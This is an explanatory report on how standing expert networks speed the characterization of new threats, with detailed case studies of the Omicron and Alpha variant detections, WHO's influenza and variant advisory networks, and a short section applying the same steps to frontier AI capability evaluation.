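# Standing expert networks and the fast characterization of new threats, from virus variants to frontier AI

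## What it takes to characterize a new threat within days

Characterizing a new threat means finding out what it can do, whom it affects and how badly, well enough for officials to make a first decision. A full scientific account can take years. The threat may be a virus variant, a flaw in widely used software, a damaged reactor or an AI model with abilities that earlier models lacked. The first decision is usually limited, such as whether to warn hospitals, rush out a software patch, tell people to stay indoors or wait.

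Experts have produced the first usable answers about some threats within days, as they did for the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in 2021. One explanation is that people had done much of the work before the threat appeared. A standing network is a set of people and organisations whose roles, channels and methods are agreed before they are needed. Surge capacity is the extra experts and equipment that a government or company brings in once an event has begun. Responses to most emergencies use both, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the standing network.

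### Between discovery and response

Characterization comes between discovery and response. Discovery ends once somebody has noticed a possible threat, and response covers the acts that reduce the harm, such as vaccinating, patching or evacuating. Organisations in several fields treat characterization as a separate job. The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes risk assessment from risk management and risk communication. The operations manual of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2019) lists five roles for the agency in a nuclear emergency, and judging the accident's likely course and consequences is a separate role from passing on notifications or arranging help. In computer security, FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, publishes a catalogue of tasks called the *CSIRT Services Framework v2.0*. It has separate entries for discovering a software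 vulnerability, taking in reports of it, analysing it, coordinating the people affected and disclosing it.

### The steps

Health authorities must detect a threat before they can characterize it, and they look for signs in two ways. WHO's *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events* (2012) calls these indicator-based and event-based surveillance. Indicator-based surveillance routinely counts cases of known diseases, often with a threshold that triggers an alert. Event-based surveillance gathers unstructured reports from clinics, news media and the public, including reports of illness clusters that fit no familiar disease. A new threat is more likely to turn up in these reports, because routine counts need a case definition and nobody has written one for it yet.

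Most signs of a new threat are false alarms, so someone has to confirm that the event is real. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that South Sudan's surveillance system produced 414,057 alerts after August 2023. Officials verified 7 per cent of them and confirmed nine outbreaks, about one for every 46,000 alerts. WHO's manual has a short checklist for sorting alerts: whether the report comes from an official source, whether independent sources agree, whether it gives a time, place and people, whether it describes symptoms, and whether something similar has happened before.

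Next, the investigators need a specimen or some other access to the threat, such as patient samples for a virus, a working copy of the program for a software flaw, or plant readings for a reactor accident. They often depend on others to provide it. The IAEA, for example, needs timely technical information from the country where the accident happened, and that country's duty to provide it varies with the event. The agency collects facts about facilities in its own databases so that it has less to ask for during an accident.

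The next step is to measure the threat and compare the result with a baseline, meaning earlier measurements made the same way. A single measurement is hard to interpret without one. A laboratory that measures how fast a variant spreads, for example, would compare that rate with the previous variant's, measured by the same method in the same population.

The team next judges the consequences. WHO divides this judgement into hazard (what is causing the event and what harm it does), exposure (how many people have encountered it and how many of them are susceptible) and context (local conditions that make matters better or worse, such as the number of clinics or farming habits). The team combines the likelihood of harm with its probable size to assign a level of risk. Most of these judgements are qualitative and rest on expert opinion, so the team also states its confidence, which is lower for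 an unconfirmed newspaper story than for first-hand accounts from clinicians backed by historical records. According to the manual, managers often overlook the choice of disciplines for the team, and scientists tend to concentrate on identifying the hazard at the expense of the context. The method is still in use, and WHO's *User manual for the Member State Rapid Risk Assessment (MS-RRA) tool* includes hazard, exposure, context and stated confidence.

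Finally, the team reports its assessment to decision-makers in a form they can use. WHO, for example, pairs its risk levels with actions. A low risk calls for routine monitoring, while a very high risk calls for immediate attention from senior managers, even at night, and a command structure within hours.

In practice the steps overlap. In urgent cases, WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* allows officials to make a first estimate before fully verifying the event, and to revise the estimate as information comes in.

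### The same steps for an AI model

In AI, the equivalent of a virus specimen is the model itself. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. The score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, with careful prompts or access to outside tools. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that good elicitation helps testers avoid underestimating a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about one test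 configuration. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release, so a quick first answer may well be too low. Companies run many frontier models on their own servers, so outsiders can test those models only on the company's terms. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it.

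### Two clocks

"Within days" means little without a starting point. The count can start at the first sign of the threat, such as the first patient's symptoms, even if nobody understood it at the time, or at the first report to a body responsible for acting. These two dates can be far apart.

Public health has the best data on this because of a target called 7-1-7: detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Eleven events met all three targets. The median time to detection was 6 days, with a range of 0 to 157. For diseases carried by insects and ticks, such as dengue, the median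 was 38 days to detection and 4 days from notification to the end of the early response actions. Response time measured from notification can therefore leave out most of the delay.

These figures are only a rough guide to characterization, because the seven "response" actions include treatment and public countermeasures as well as characterization steps such as laboratory confirmation and a first risk assessment.

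Reporting rules can hide delays between the first signs of a threat and its notification. Countries must notify WHO of a qualifying event within 24 hours of assessing it, so a government that takes three weeks over its assessment can still notify on time. For AI models, the delay is usually counted from public release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared seven days after the model's release, but the developer may have seen the first signs of a new ability much earlier, in training.

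### Why preparation dominates the arithmetic

When preparation takes much longer than testing, preparing in advance saves more time than testing faster. In a hypothetical case, testing a new threat takes 5 days, while signing contracts, arranging access and recruiting the testers takes 90. A team that starts all of this on the day of the first report finishes after 95 days. Buying better equipment that halves the testing time would cut the total to 92.5 days, while completing the preparation beforehand would cut it to 5.

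Partial preparation helps less than one might hope. Let *p* be the share of the preparation that the team has finished in advance. The time to an answer is then

5 + 90 × (1 − *p*) days.

An answer within seven days is possible only if no more than 2 of the 90 days remain, so *p* must be at least 88/90, or about 98 per cent. If the tasks instead run side by side, and contracts take 90 days, access 60 and recruitment 30, then finishing access and recruitment early saves no time, because everyone still has to wait for the contracts.

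The 90-day delay is the weakest assumption in this arithmetic, because emergencies shorten delays. Lawyers work through the weekend, laboratories drop other projects, and ministers waive procurement rules. If this cuts the delay to 10 days, the unprepared team answers after 15 days, and preparation saves 10 days instead of 90. How far the delay can shrink is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for a contract, which people can hurry, than for a baseline, which they mostly cannot.

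In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated whether governments could field particular capabilities in time during imagined AI crises. They judged that in the vast majority of cases a government could not do so without specific preparation, though biological and cyber scenarios fared better because existing institutions could absorb part of the work. In scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, the same problem as having to wait for contracts. This was a small pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team, which did the rating itself, treats the results as tentative.

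### What a standing network may supply

Six things could move work from after the first report to before it.

1. A steady feed of observations, such as genomic surveillance, the routine sequencing of virus samples to notice new variants. In the five-country study by Bochner and colleagues, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease.
2. Access to the specimen, on terms settled in advance. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements that provide for evaluating models before release, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The companies were Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has since become CAISSI, and such agreements remain voluntary, according to NIST's page on the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
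3. Shared measures with a baseline, so that results from different laboratories mean the same thing and a new case has something to stand beside.
4. People who already trust one another and may legally share what they know. Trust without permission leaves a specialist unable to send the file. Permission without trust often produces a file with the interesting parts removed.
5. A convening rule, meaning an agreement made in advance on who calls the experts together, and on what sign. At the IAEA, a notification through the emergency channels starts the assessment, and on-call officers, among them a specialist in nuclear installations, are available at all hours.
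6. Money and practice in quiet periods. Lack of ready resources was the most common obstacle to response in the five-country study. Bochner and colleagues also cite earlier research from Nigeria, where a standing fund for outbreak investigations led to faster responses.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a shorter list of three elements common to the regimes for nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure: commitments made in advance to notify and coordinate, procedures that work across organisations, and standing places to meet. Mengesha also explains why standby capacity is so hard to fund between emergencies. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so each party has a reason to leave the cost to others.

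### Three claims of different strength

Advocates of standing networks can mean quite different things, and the evidence that would refute them differs accordingly.

The strongest claim about standing expert networks is that nobody can characterize a new threat within days without one. A single group that reached a sound answer just as fast with no prior arrangements would disprove it. The internet worm of 1988 may be a counterexample, since programmers analyzed it before any computer emergency team existed. Defenders of the claim might reply that the programmers already knew one another, but the claim becomes very hard to test if any group of acquaintances counts as a network.

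A more modest claim is that a network saves time. Testing it requires comparing similar threats, some with a network and some without, and measuring time the same way for all of them. The claim would fail if unprepared groups were about as fast, or if surge capacity usually made up the difference. It would also matter much less if the long delays came from elsewhere, such as officials who had the answer and did nothing with it.

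A network may also improve the answer, with fewer errors or better-judged confidence, but records of speed cannot show whether it does. Testing this would require comparing first answers with what scientists later established, to see whether those from networks needed fewer corrections. They might need more, because people who train together on one kind of threat may mistake other threats for it. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations failed to anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. That was a failure of planning rather than of a particular expert network, but a network built around influenza could make the same mistake.

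### Why a list of successes misleads

Famous cases of fast characterization cannot show by themselves whether standing networks help. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that someone gathers ten quick answers and finds a standing network behind nine. If nine in ten of all new threats arise where networks exist, we would expect nine even if the networks made no difference. Judging their effect also requires the cases this collection leaves out: slow answers where a network existed, fast answers where none did, and signs that a network investigated for weeks before they proved harmless.

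Even careful datasets have this problem. The countries in the five-country study picked their own events, choosing ones that represented their main risks and had data available. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers a larger set of events, from Thailand between January 2024 and mid-2025. Of the 827 events with complete dates, 410, or half, met all three targets. The share for all 1,435 events could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if every event with missing dates failed, to 71 per cent, if every one succeeded. Poorly documented events may well be the badly handled ones, which would put the true share nearer the lower figure, but this can't be confirmed from the data.

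Even a complete list would not isolate the effect of networks, because countries and companies that pay for them also tend to pay for good laboratories and skilled staff, and might have been quick anyway. Comparing one place before and after it sets up a network partly avoids this problem. The Nigerian research on the outbreak fund is therefore more persuasive than a longer list of successes would be, at least about the effect of ready money.

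## The sequencing networks of southern Africa and Britain

Scientists in South Africa and Botswana recognised the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, about a week after cases began to rise. A year earlier, scientists in Britain raised the alarm about the Alpha variant eleven weeks after its first known sample, although they had one of the most elaborate monitoring systems in the world. Both groups used sequencing, which means reading the virus's genetic material to find mutations. Both variants were later classified as variants of concern, the highest category for a variant that has become more dangerous.

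### A network built on HIV research

The Network for Genomic Surveillance in South Africa (NGS-SA) was founded in May 2020, according to *A genomics network established to respond rapidly to public health threats* (Msomi, Mlisana and colleagues, 2020), though other accounts say March or June. The South African Medical Research Council and the Department of Science and Innovation funded it with grants. The founders wanted to sequence at least 10,000 virus samples and had sequenced 500 by late July. According to *Why South Africa keeps detecting COVID-19 variants like omicron* (Adepoju, 2021), the first members were five large laboratories of the National Health Laboratory Service, which serves the public sector, and their partner universities. Private testing companies joined later. The National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD), the public institute that tracks epidemics, was also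 a member.

The network was thus surge capacity for the original virus and became a standing network only for the variants that followed. South Africa runs the world's largest HIV treatment programme, and its laboratories had already learned to sequence by monitoring HIV for drug resistance. According to *Leveraging South African HIV research to define SARS‐CoV‐2 immunity*, seven of the network's eight leaders had worked on HIV.

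By late 2021 the network had seven sequencing hubs. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hubs got their samples. Every week, public and private laboratories sent them a random selection of leftover material from ordinary diagnostic tests. Ethics committees at six universities had approved the work in advance and waived the requirement for individual consent, so a laboratory could pass on a specimen without tracing the person it came from.

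The hubs sequenced a small share of cases. By December 2021 South Africa had published genomes for about 0.8 per cent of its confirmed infections, against nearly 4 per cent in the United States and 54 per cent in Iceland. But the chance of noticing a new variant depends more on the number of randomly chosen genomes than on the share of cases sequenced. If a variant causes 3 per cent of infections, the chance that 100 random genomes include it at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. That chance is nearly the same whether a country has ten thousand cases in a week or a million.

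Botswana had a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The Botswana Harvard HIV Reference Laboratory in Gaborone belongs to a research partnership that Harvard and Botswana's government set up in 1996. Every week, laboratories across the country sent it randomly selected positive samples as part of the national vaccination plan. By December 2021 the laboratory had sequenced more than 2,300 coronaviruses, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Press Conference with Sikhulile Moyo, Roger Shapiro and Joseph Makhema* (2021).

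NGS-SA had also done a similar search before, when cases surged in the Eastern Cape in November 2020. *A year of genomic surveillance reveals how the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic unfolded* describes how the network took extra samples there and found the Beta variant.

### November 2021, day by day

The first sign of Omicron came from a widely used PCR test. The test looks for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, including one in the S gene, which encodes the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells. On 4 November Alicia Vermeulen, a scientist at the private Lancet Laboratories in Pretoria, saw a positive result with no S-gene signal in a batch of roughly 300 samples (Barry 2022, *What South Africa tells us about Omicron*). By 11 November the laboratory was seeing more of these results. Lancet reviewed results from its Johannesburg laboratory and alerted the NICD, which began to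 check the public laboratories' results.

Staff could interpret this dropout because they knew which variants had been circulating. Alpha caused the same dropout, but the NICD's scientists had not seen Alpha in the country since August, and Delta, then the dominant variant, did not cause it. A rising number of dropouts therefore suggested that something else was spreading, and the laboratories gave those samples priority for sequencing.

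On Friday 19 November Raquel Viana, Lancet's head of science, sequenced eight of the samples and found a large number of mutations. She wondered whether something had gone wrong, then telephoned Daniel Amoako, a sequencing specialist at the NICD. Amoako's team spent the weekend retesting the eight samples and found the same mutations, according to NDTV's *It Was Scary* (2021). They too suspected a mistake at first.

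Different evidence led NGS-SA's leaders to the same province, Gauteng, which includes Johannesburg and Pretoria. Cases there were rising from a very low level, and Barry adds that the amount of virus in Pretoria's wastewater had climbed sharply from 15 November. On the 19th the network decided to sequence more samples from Gauteng. Judging by his interview in *How South African Researchers Identified the Omicron Variant of COVID* (Chotiner, 2021), the network's head, Tulio de Oliveira, seems to have heard about Lancet's genomes only on the following Tuesday, after one member of the network had spent four days checking the result.

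The eight samples had been chosen for the dropout, so they could not show how common the variant was. To find out, the scientists sequenced 32 routine diagnostic samples from several places in Gauteng, chosen without regard to the dropout, and found the variant in 29, or 91 per cent. With so few samples, the true share could have been nearer three quarters, but even that ruled out a small local cluster.

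In Gaborone, meanwhile, Sikhulile Moyo's laboratory had sequenced samples taken on 11 November from four visiting diplomats. The mutations looked wrong, so the staff checked their procedures and repeated the analysis. The laboratory's rules required it to report any strange finding to the health ministry, which it did on Monday 22 November. The ministry replied with the travellers' details, which showed that the four had travelled together.

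Moyo's team uploaded its genomes to GISAID, an international database of virus sequences, at about nine on Tuesday morning. (Barry gives Monday, but Moyo and the paper by Viana and colleagues both give Tuesday the 23rd.) South African scientists uploaded six genomes of their own a few hours later. NICD staff then found matching sequences from Botswana and Hong Kong.

Anne von Gottberg of the NICD told Adepoju that her colleagues knew the sequences were not an error "thanks to Botswana". Contamination or a software fault in one laboratory was unlikely to produce the same long list of mutations in another country. Several of the first genomes from one make of sequencing machine did contain faults, though, which the scientists traced to how software had assembled the fragments.

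De Oliveira told colleagues in a message that Tuesday that he thought they had a new variant. He called the director general of health, who promised a meeting with the health minister within 36 hours, and wrote to WHO, where he sat on the working group on virus evolution. He then asked the heads of two large laboratories in Gauteng for more samples. He recalls in Spotlight's *Guys, I think that’s a new variant* (2022) that these arrived in under six hours, at six on Wednesday morning.

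All of the samples, more than a hundred from over thirty clinics, contained the variant. De Oliveira describes them as randomly selected, but he also says that the same PCR signal had failed in every one, and Barry agrees on that point. If the laboratories chose the samples because of this dropout, the 100 per cent result can't be used to estimate how common the variant was. It does show that the dropout was a reliable marker, so laboratories could now track the variant through ordinary test results without sequencing.

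On Wednesday 24 November the NICD and the health department notified WHO. President Cyril Ramaphosa heard the evidence on Thursday morning and asked for a press briefing at midday. WHO named the variant Omicron on Friday.

The official notification came five days after Viana's first sequences and 20 days after the first odd PCR result. That result may not have been Omicron, since the earliest sample Viana and colleagues could confirm dated from 8 November. They estimate from differences among the genomes that the viruses' last common ancestor existed around 9 October, so the variant had probably circulated for about six weeks before anyone sequenced it.

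The first assessment was also narrow, establishing only that the variant was new, heavily mutated and already common in Gauteng. Viana and colleagues later estimated that Omicron's growth rate exceeded Delta's by 0.24 per day, so its cases multiplied by about *e*^(0.24 × 7), or 5.4, each week relative to Delta's. They could not determine how much of this advantage came from easier transmission and how much from infecting people who were already immune. They also warned that early samples chosen because they showed the dropout might have inflated the estimate. Assessing severity and vaccine effectiveness took weeks of hospital records and laboratory work.

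The news spread through personal contacts at almost every step. Viana phoned Amoako, de Oliveira messaged his network, and Moyo, whose doctorate de Oliveira had supervised, compared notes with him after the uploads. Botswana's reporting rule is the clearest example of a written trigger. In South Africa, the practice seems to have been for de Oliveira to call people together when he was worried, which worked very well but depended heavily on him.

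### GISAID and the Pango names

GISAID began in 2008 as a place to share influenza genomes. Its users register and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, which gives those laboratories a reason to upload before they publish. GISAID let South Africa and Botswana check each other's work within hours, without either asking the other for a sample. Biologists elsewhere could also examine the genomes straight away, and some in Britain began discussing the mutations before the variant had a name.

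The name B.1.1.529 comes from the Pango system, which records descent. The variant is a branch of B.1.1, as is Alpha, or B.1.1.7. A biologist can tell from the label where a virus sits in the family tree, and the label avoids naming the virus after a place, as Quartz's *Why is the new covid variant in southern Africa called B.1.1.529* points out. People propose new lineages on a public website, cov-lineages' *pango-designation*, where entry numbers had passed 2,500 by April 2024.

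A formal Pango designation requires enough good-quality genomes and is different from the lineage that a program estimates for a sequence. Software assigned Botswana's four genomes to B.1.1.263, the nearest known lineage, but Moyo's team rejected the match because B.1.1.263 had far fewer mutations. Automatic classifiers tend to place a new threat in the closest existing category, so somebody has to check the fit. The new designation came on 24 November, one day after the uploads, and gave laboratories everywhere one name for what they were looking for.

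### Travel bans as a penalty for reporting

Britain restricted travel from southern Africa on 26 November, and the United States and much of Europe followed within days. Japan, Israel and Morocco barred all foreign visitors. South Africa's tourism industry body estimated that the bans could cost 25 billion rand (about $1.6 billion) in lost revenue. The bans also stopped flights that carried laboratory supplies, and Moyo warned in early December that his chemicals might run out just as he needed to sequence several times as many samples. Some South African researchers received death threats, and some laboratories needed armed guards.

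The bans had a rationale. *How South African scientists discovered Omicron*, by Lister and McKenzie, found that about 90 per cent of the Omicron infections recorded in Europe by the end of November involved people who had travelled from or through southern Africa. But health authorities were checking those travellers most closely, which would raise the figure. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in a sample from 19 November, a week before the bans, and none of Scotland's first nine cases had a travel history. By mid-December the variant had reached 87 countries. The bans may have slowed it somewhat, but they came too late to keep it out.

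De Oliveira told Chotiner that he could not imagine other developing countries sharing information after seeing this. His worry combines two decisions, whether to report a variant and whether to look for one at all. A government acting only in its own interest would pay for sequencing if

*B* > *C* + *q* × *L*,

where *B* is the value to that country of an early warning, *C* the cost of sequencing, *q* the chance of being the first to report a dangerous variant and *L* the loss from the bans that follow. The benefit to every other country appears nowhere in this inequality. Bans raise *L*, so fewer governments would find sequencing worthwhile.

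A laboratory gains little by hiding a finding that others are about to publish. Botswana and Hong Kong had the same virus, so silence would have given South Africa a few days at most. De Oliveira remembers Ramaphosa reasoning similarly that the news would leak anyway. The bans are therefore more likely to discourage countries from looking for new variants than from reporting them. Wolfgang Preiser, a virologist at Stellenbosch University, told Reuters in the story NDTV carried that looking is quite an investment, and that other countries might decide it was not worth the bother.

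There is little evidence that travel bans have discouraged countries from looking for or reporting new variants. Many countries had closed their borders to British travellers over Alpha in December 2020, so South Africa's scientists knew bans were likely when they found Omicron, but they still reported it within days. In April 2022 de Oliveira publicly announced two further Omicron lineages. However, a committed network with an international reputation is the least likely to be put off. Countries that were still deciding whether to build a laboratory are a greater concern, and a decision not to build one is hard to detect.

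### Britain's consortium

The COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium (COG-UK) started in March 2020, and the founders of NGS-SA modelled their principles on it. Its initial £20 million came from the government, the public research funder UKRI and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genome centre near Cambridge. Universities around the country sequenced samples from nearby hospitals, while the Sanger Institute sequenced large numbers from the national testing programme. They all put their results into a shared computing system called CLIMB, which kept the genomes in one place and one format. The public health agencies of the four nations were also partners, and because they held the patients' records, they could connect a genome with a person's age, address and illness.

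The system was large but slow for an emergency. In late December 2020 genomes typically came about two weeks after the test, according to the Public Health England briefing of 28 December. A year later England was sequencing around 10 per cent of positive PCR tests, and a result still took 8 to 14 days, as *Enhancing epidemiological surveillance of the emergence of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* reports. Lancet's first Omicron results came three to five days after the samples, and Botswana's after about a week. These two figures are for particular batches, one of which got priority, and von Gottberg still listed turnaround among the things South Africa needed to improve.

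### Why Alpha took eleven weeks

The earliest Alpha genome in the consortium's data came from Kent, in south-east England, on 20 September 2020. By early November the variant caused about 5 per cent of England's cases, according to *Spatio-temporal surveillance and early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*, though nobody knew this at the time. England was then in its second lockdown. Susan Hopkins of Public Health England (PHE), the government's health agency, told a press briefing that infections in Kent and Medway were rising towards the end of November while the restrictions were working elsewhere, as reported in The BMJ's *What have we learnt about the new variant in the UK?*

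Investigators first looked for ordinary causes in Kent, such as a large workplace outbreak or a change in people's behaviour, and found none. Several researchers were therefore looking at virus genomes from the county, and presented a family tree at a regular Tuesday videoconference on 8 December. Half the Kent cases belonged to one variant, on a branch well apart from the rest. Kupferschmidt reports in *Fast-spreading virus variants raise alarms* that Nick Loman of the University of Birmingham, who attended, said he had never seen a part of the tree like it.

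*Expanding cluster of a SARS-COV-2 variant in Kent and London* (Chand, Myers and colleagues, 2020) set out the preliminary findings on 10 December. A paper for ministers, *New variant SRS-CoV-2* (2020), followed on 13 December. PHE classed Alpha as a variant of concern on 18 December, and the next day Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced tighter restrictions for London and the south-east.

| | Alpha in Britain | Omicron in southern Africa |
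|---|---|---|
| Earliest confirmed sample | 20 September 2020 | 8 November 2021 |
| Scientists notice the unusual genomes | 8 December 2020 | 19 November 2021 |
| Days from sample to notice | 79 | 11 |
| Variant of concern | 18 December 2020 (PHE) | 26 November 2021 (WHO) |
| Days from notice to designation | 10 | 7 |

Almost all of the difference in timing came from how long each group took to notice the threat. After that, both needed about the same time to persuade officials of it.

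Chand and colleagues used only routine data that Public Health England (PHE) and the consortium already had, but the dates suggest that the British scientists did not have the clearest evidence for all 79 days. PHE's *Investigation of novel SARS-COV-2 variant* describes that evidence, a cluster of 117 similar genomes from Kent, from samples of 10 to 18 November. With a lag of two weeks, most of these genomes would have reached the database between about 24 November and 2 December, one or two weeks before the scientists examined them.

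For most of the earlier period, there were few Alpha genomes to notice. Only 4 per cent of the Kent cases in the analysis, 255 of 6,130, had genomes. At that rate, a district with 1,000 cases, 5 per cent of them Alpha, would produce 40 genomes, of which two would be Alpha. Two related genomes are unremarkable because they might come from one household.

The PCR results contained a faster signal. Alpha causes the S-gene dropout, and the estimate of 5 per cent for early November comes from dropout data that researchers analysed afterwards. But researchers did not use the dropout to screen for variants until December 2020, when they learned that it indicated Alpha. The deletion that causes it had also appeared in other viruses, so a rise in dropouts would have been harder to interpret than it was in South Africa a year later. The dropout exposed Omicron so quickly partly because researchers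 had learned from Alpha that it could indicate a new variant.

The British scientists also had little reason to expect a dangerous variant. Hopkins pointed out that the virus mutates constantly and that eight major lineages had already formed by March. Until then, mutations had made little difference to the course of the pandemic. A lineage can also grow by luck, for example when one infected person attends a crowded wedding. To show that the virus itself had changed, scientists had to compare its growth with that of other lineages spreading in similar conditions. They did this for Alpha only after the situation in Kent made them suspicious. De Oliveira's group had also noticed a fast-spreading lineage with a mutation called N501Y, which alerted British scientists to the same mutation in Alpha.

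The consortium had no routine for combining its genomes with case counts to check every week whether each lineage was growing faster than the others. People studying the epidemic raised that question only after they had run out of other explanations. A weekly check might have raised the alarm in late November, but it would also have flagged many harmless lineages, and someone would have had to investigate each of them.

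Omicron was easier to recognize than Alpha. It had more than 30 mutations in the spike protein, against eight in Alpha. It appeared when South Africa had only about 200 cases a day, so a small rise stood out, and virologists already knew that variants could matter. Beta is a better comparison with Alpha. NGS-SA found it in the last months of 2020, without those advantages, by requesting extra samples as soon as cases surged in one province. South Africa sequenced a much smaller share of its infections than Britain did, but it seems to have benefited from its habit of treating an unexplained rise in cases as a reason to sequence.

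### After the emergency money

The UK Health Security Agency, the permanent public body that replaced PHE in October 2021, took over England's routine sequencing from the consortium, a temporary group of researchers that has since closed. Some of the consortium's expertise stayed at the Sanger Institute, whose Genomic Surveillance Unit partnered with de Oliveira's centre at Stellenbosch University. Lythgoe, writing for the unit, announced that de Oliveira would also become its deputy director.

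NGS-SA continued with outside help. A World Bank project that began in June 2022 has paid for equipment, chemicals and staff, and the network has expanded its work to malaria, cholera and influenza, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening Genomic Surveillance in Africa* (2025). By April 2025 the project had supported the sequencing of more than 10,000 coronavirus genomes, of which 4,277 had gone to GISAID. De Oliveira co-wrote the article, so its assessment is hardly neutral. Project grants can also end more easily than national budget funding.

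Working on other diseases is also a better use of quiet periods than waiting for the next coronavirus variant, because it maintains staff's skills and gives laboratories a reason to stay open. The World Bank article gives an example from Senegal. Abdou Padane, a scientist there, spent several months training at de Oliveira's centre and then set up sequencing at his own institute. When chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, broke out in 2023, his team produced the country's first genomes of the virus, with help from South Africa, and identified a strain distinct from those in previous outbreaks.

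## The World Health Organization's standing advisers on virus variants

When South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021, WHO already had a panel of outside experts to assess variants and written definitions for them to apply. WHO declared Omicron a variant of concern two days later. It had used a similar system for influenza since 1952.

### The influenza network

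A vaccine failure helped to start the influenza network. In 1947 the US military's influenza vaccine gave no significant protection against that year's virus, and laboratory tests showed that the virus had changed too much from the vaccine strain. The commission preparing to create WHO set up a World Influenza Centre in London, which trained scientists from other countries in its methods. *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* (Ziegler, Mamahit and Cox, 2018) dates the network itself to a meeting of experts in Geneva in September 1952. At that time, 25 countries could report data, 21 of them in Europe and the Americas.

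The network is now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). National influenza centres collect specimens, test them and send some of the viruses to WHO collaborating centres, which compare them in detail with earlier strains. Four regulatory laboratories prepare the reference materials that vaccine makers need, and 13 other laboratories specialise in H5 bird flu. WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022) reports 148 national centres in 124 countries and seven collaborating centres. The collaborating centres receive about 20,000 virus samples a year, and WHO helps poorer countries ship them.

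Twice a year, once for each hemisphere, WHO recommends the strains for the next season's vaccines. Manufacturers need the recommendation months ahead, so the laboratories have to send samples, compare them and agree by a fixed date, even when nothing alarming has happened. The staff therefore regularly practise many of the steps a pandemic would require, and each round adds to the baseline for the next.

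The network also has a rule that a laboratory that cannot identify a virus should immediately send it to others with larger collections of reagents. Members had already agreed to this in 1997, when Hong Kong's national centre received a specimen from a child who had died of a respiratory illness during an outbreak of bird flu in poultry. The specimen tested positive for influenza A, but none of the centre's reagents could identify the subtype. The centre sent the virus to laboratories in the Netherlands, Atlanta, London and Memphis, where scientists identified it as H5N1, a bird flu virus. The rule is useful because the first laboratory can follow it without knowing that the virus is dangerous.

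WHO has since built similar networks for other diseases. Gopakumar, Paremoer and Shashikant, who criticize how WHO manages them, count 15 laboratory networks in a WHO list that runs from influenza in 1952 to coronaviruses in 2024.

### Advisers who do not decide

WHO set up a working group on the evolution of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in June 2020, six months before any health agency named a variant of concern. The group became the formal Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution (TAG-VE) in November 2021, the month Omicron appeared, according to *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues, 2022). WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution (TAG-VE)* gives June 2020 as the founding date of TAG-VE itself, but by either account the experts had worked together for more than a year before Omicron.

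WHO describes the group as independent, and its members work for universities and national institutes. The chair, Anne von Gottberg, is at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, and Christian Drosten, another member, heads virology at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Members may also help produce the evidence they assess. Tulio de Oliveira, for example, sat on the working group while leading the South African network that helped find Omicron. Such overlaps give the group early data and people who know its faults, but they also mean that scientists may help judge their own laboratories' findings.

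The group can only advise. After the Omicron meeting, WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) distinguished the group's advice from WHO's decision: the group "has advised" and WHO "has designated". Three days later, however, WHO's own European office announced in *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron* (2021) that the group had made the designation. According to The Guardian (Nigeria), the terms for another WHO panel, on the origins of new pathogens, state explicitly that the panel's recommendations are advisory and that WHO "retains full control over any subsequent decisions".

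WHO also runs the group's secretariat and calls its meetings. WHO lists six functions for the group, including alerting WHO to worrying mutations, but none sets a threshold at which WHO must convene it. This is a weaker convening rule than the influenza laboratories had for an unidentified virus. The arrangement worked quickly in November 2021, after South Africa notified WHO officially and de Oliveira wrote to it directly. If the signs were more ambiguous, much would depend on the judgement of a few officials.

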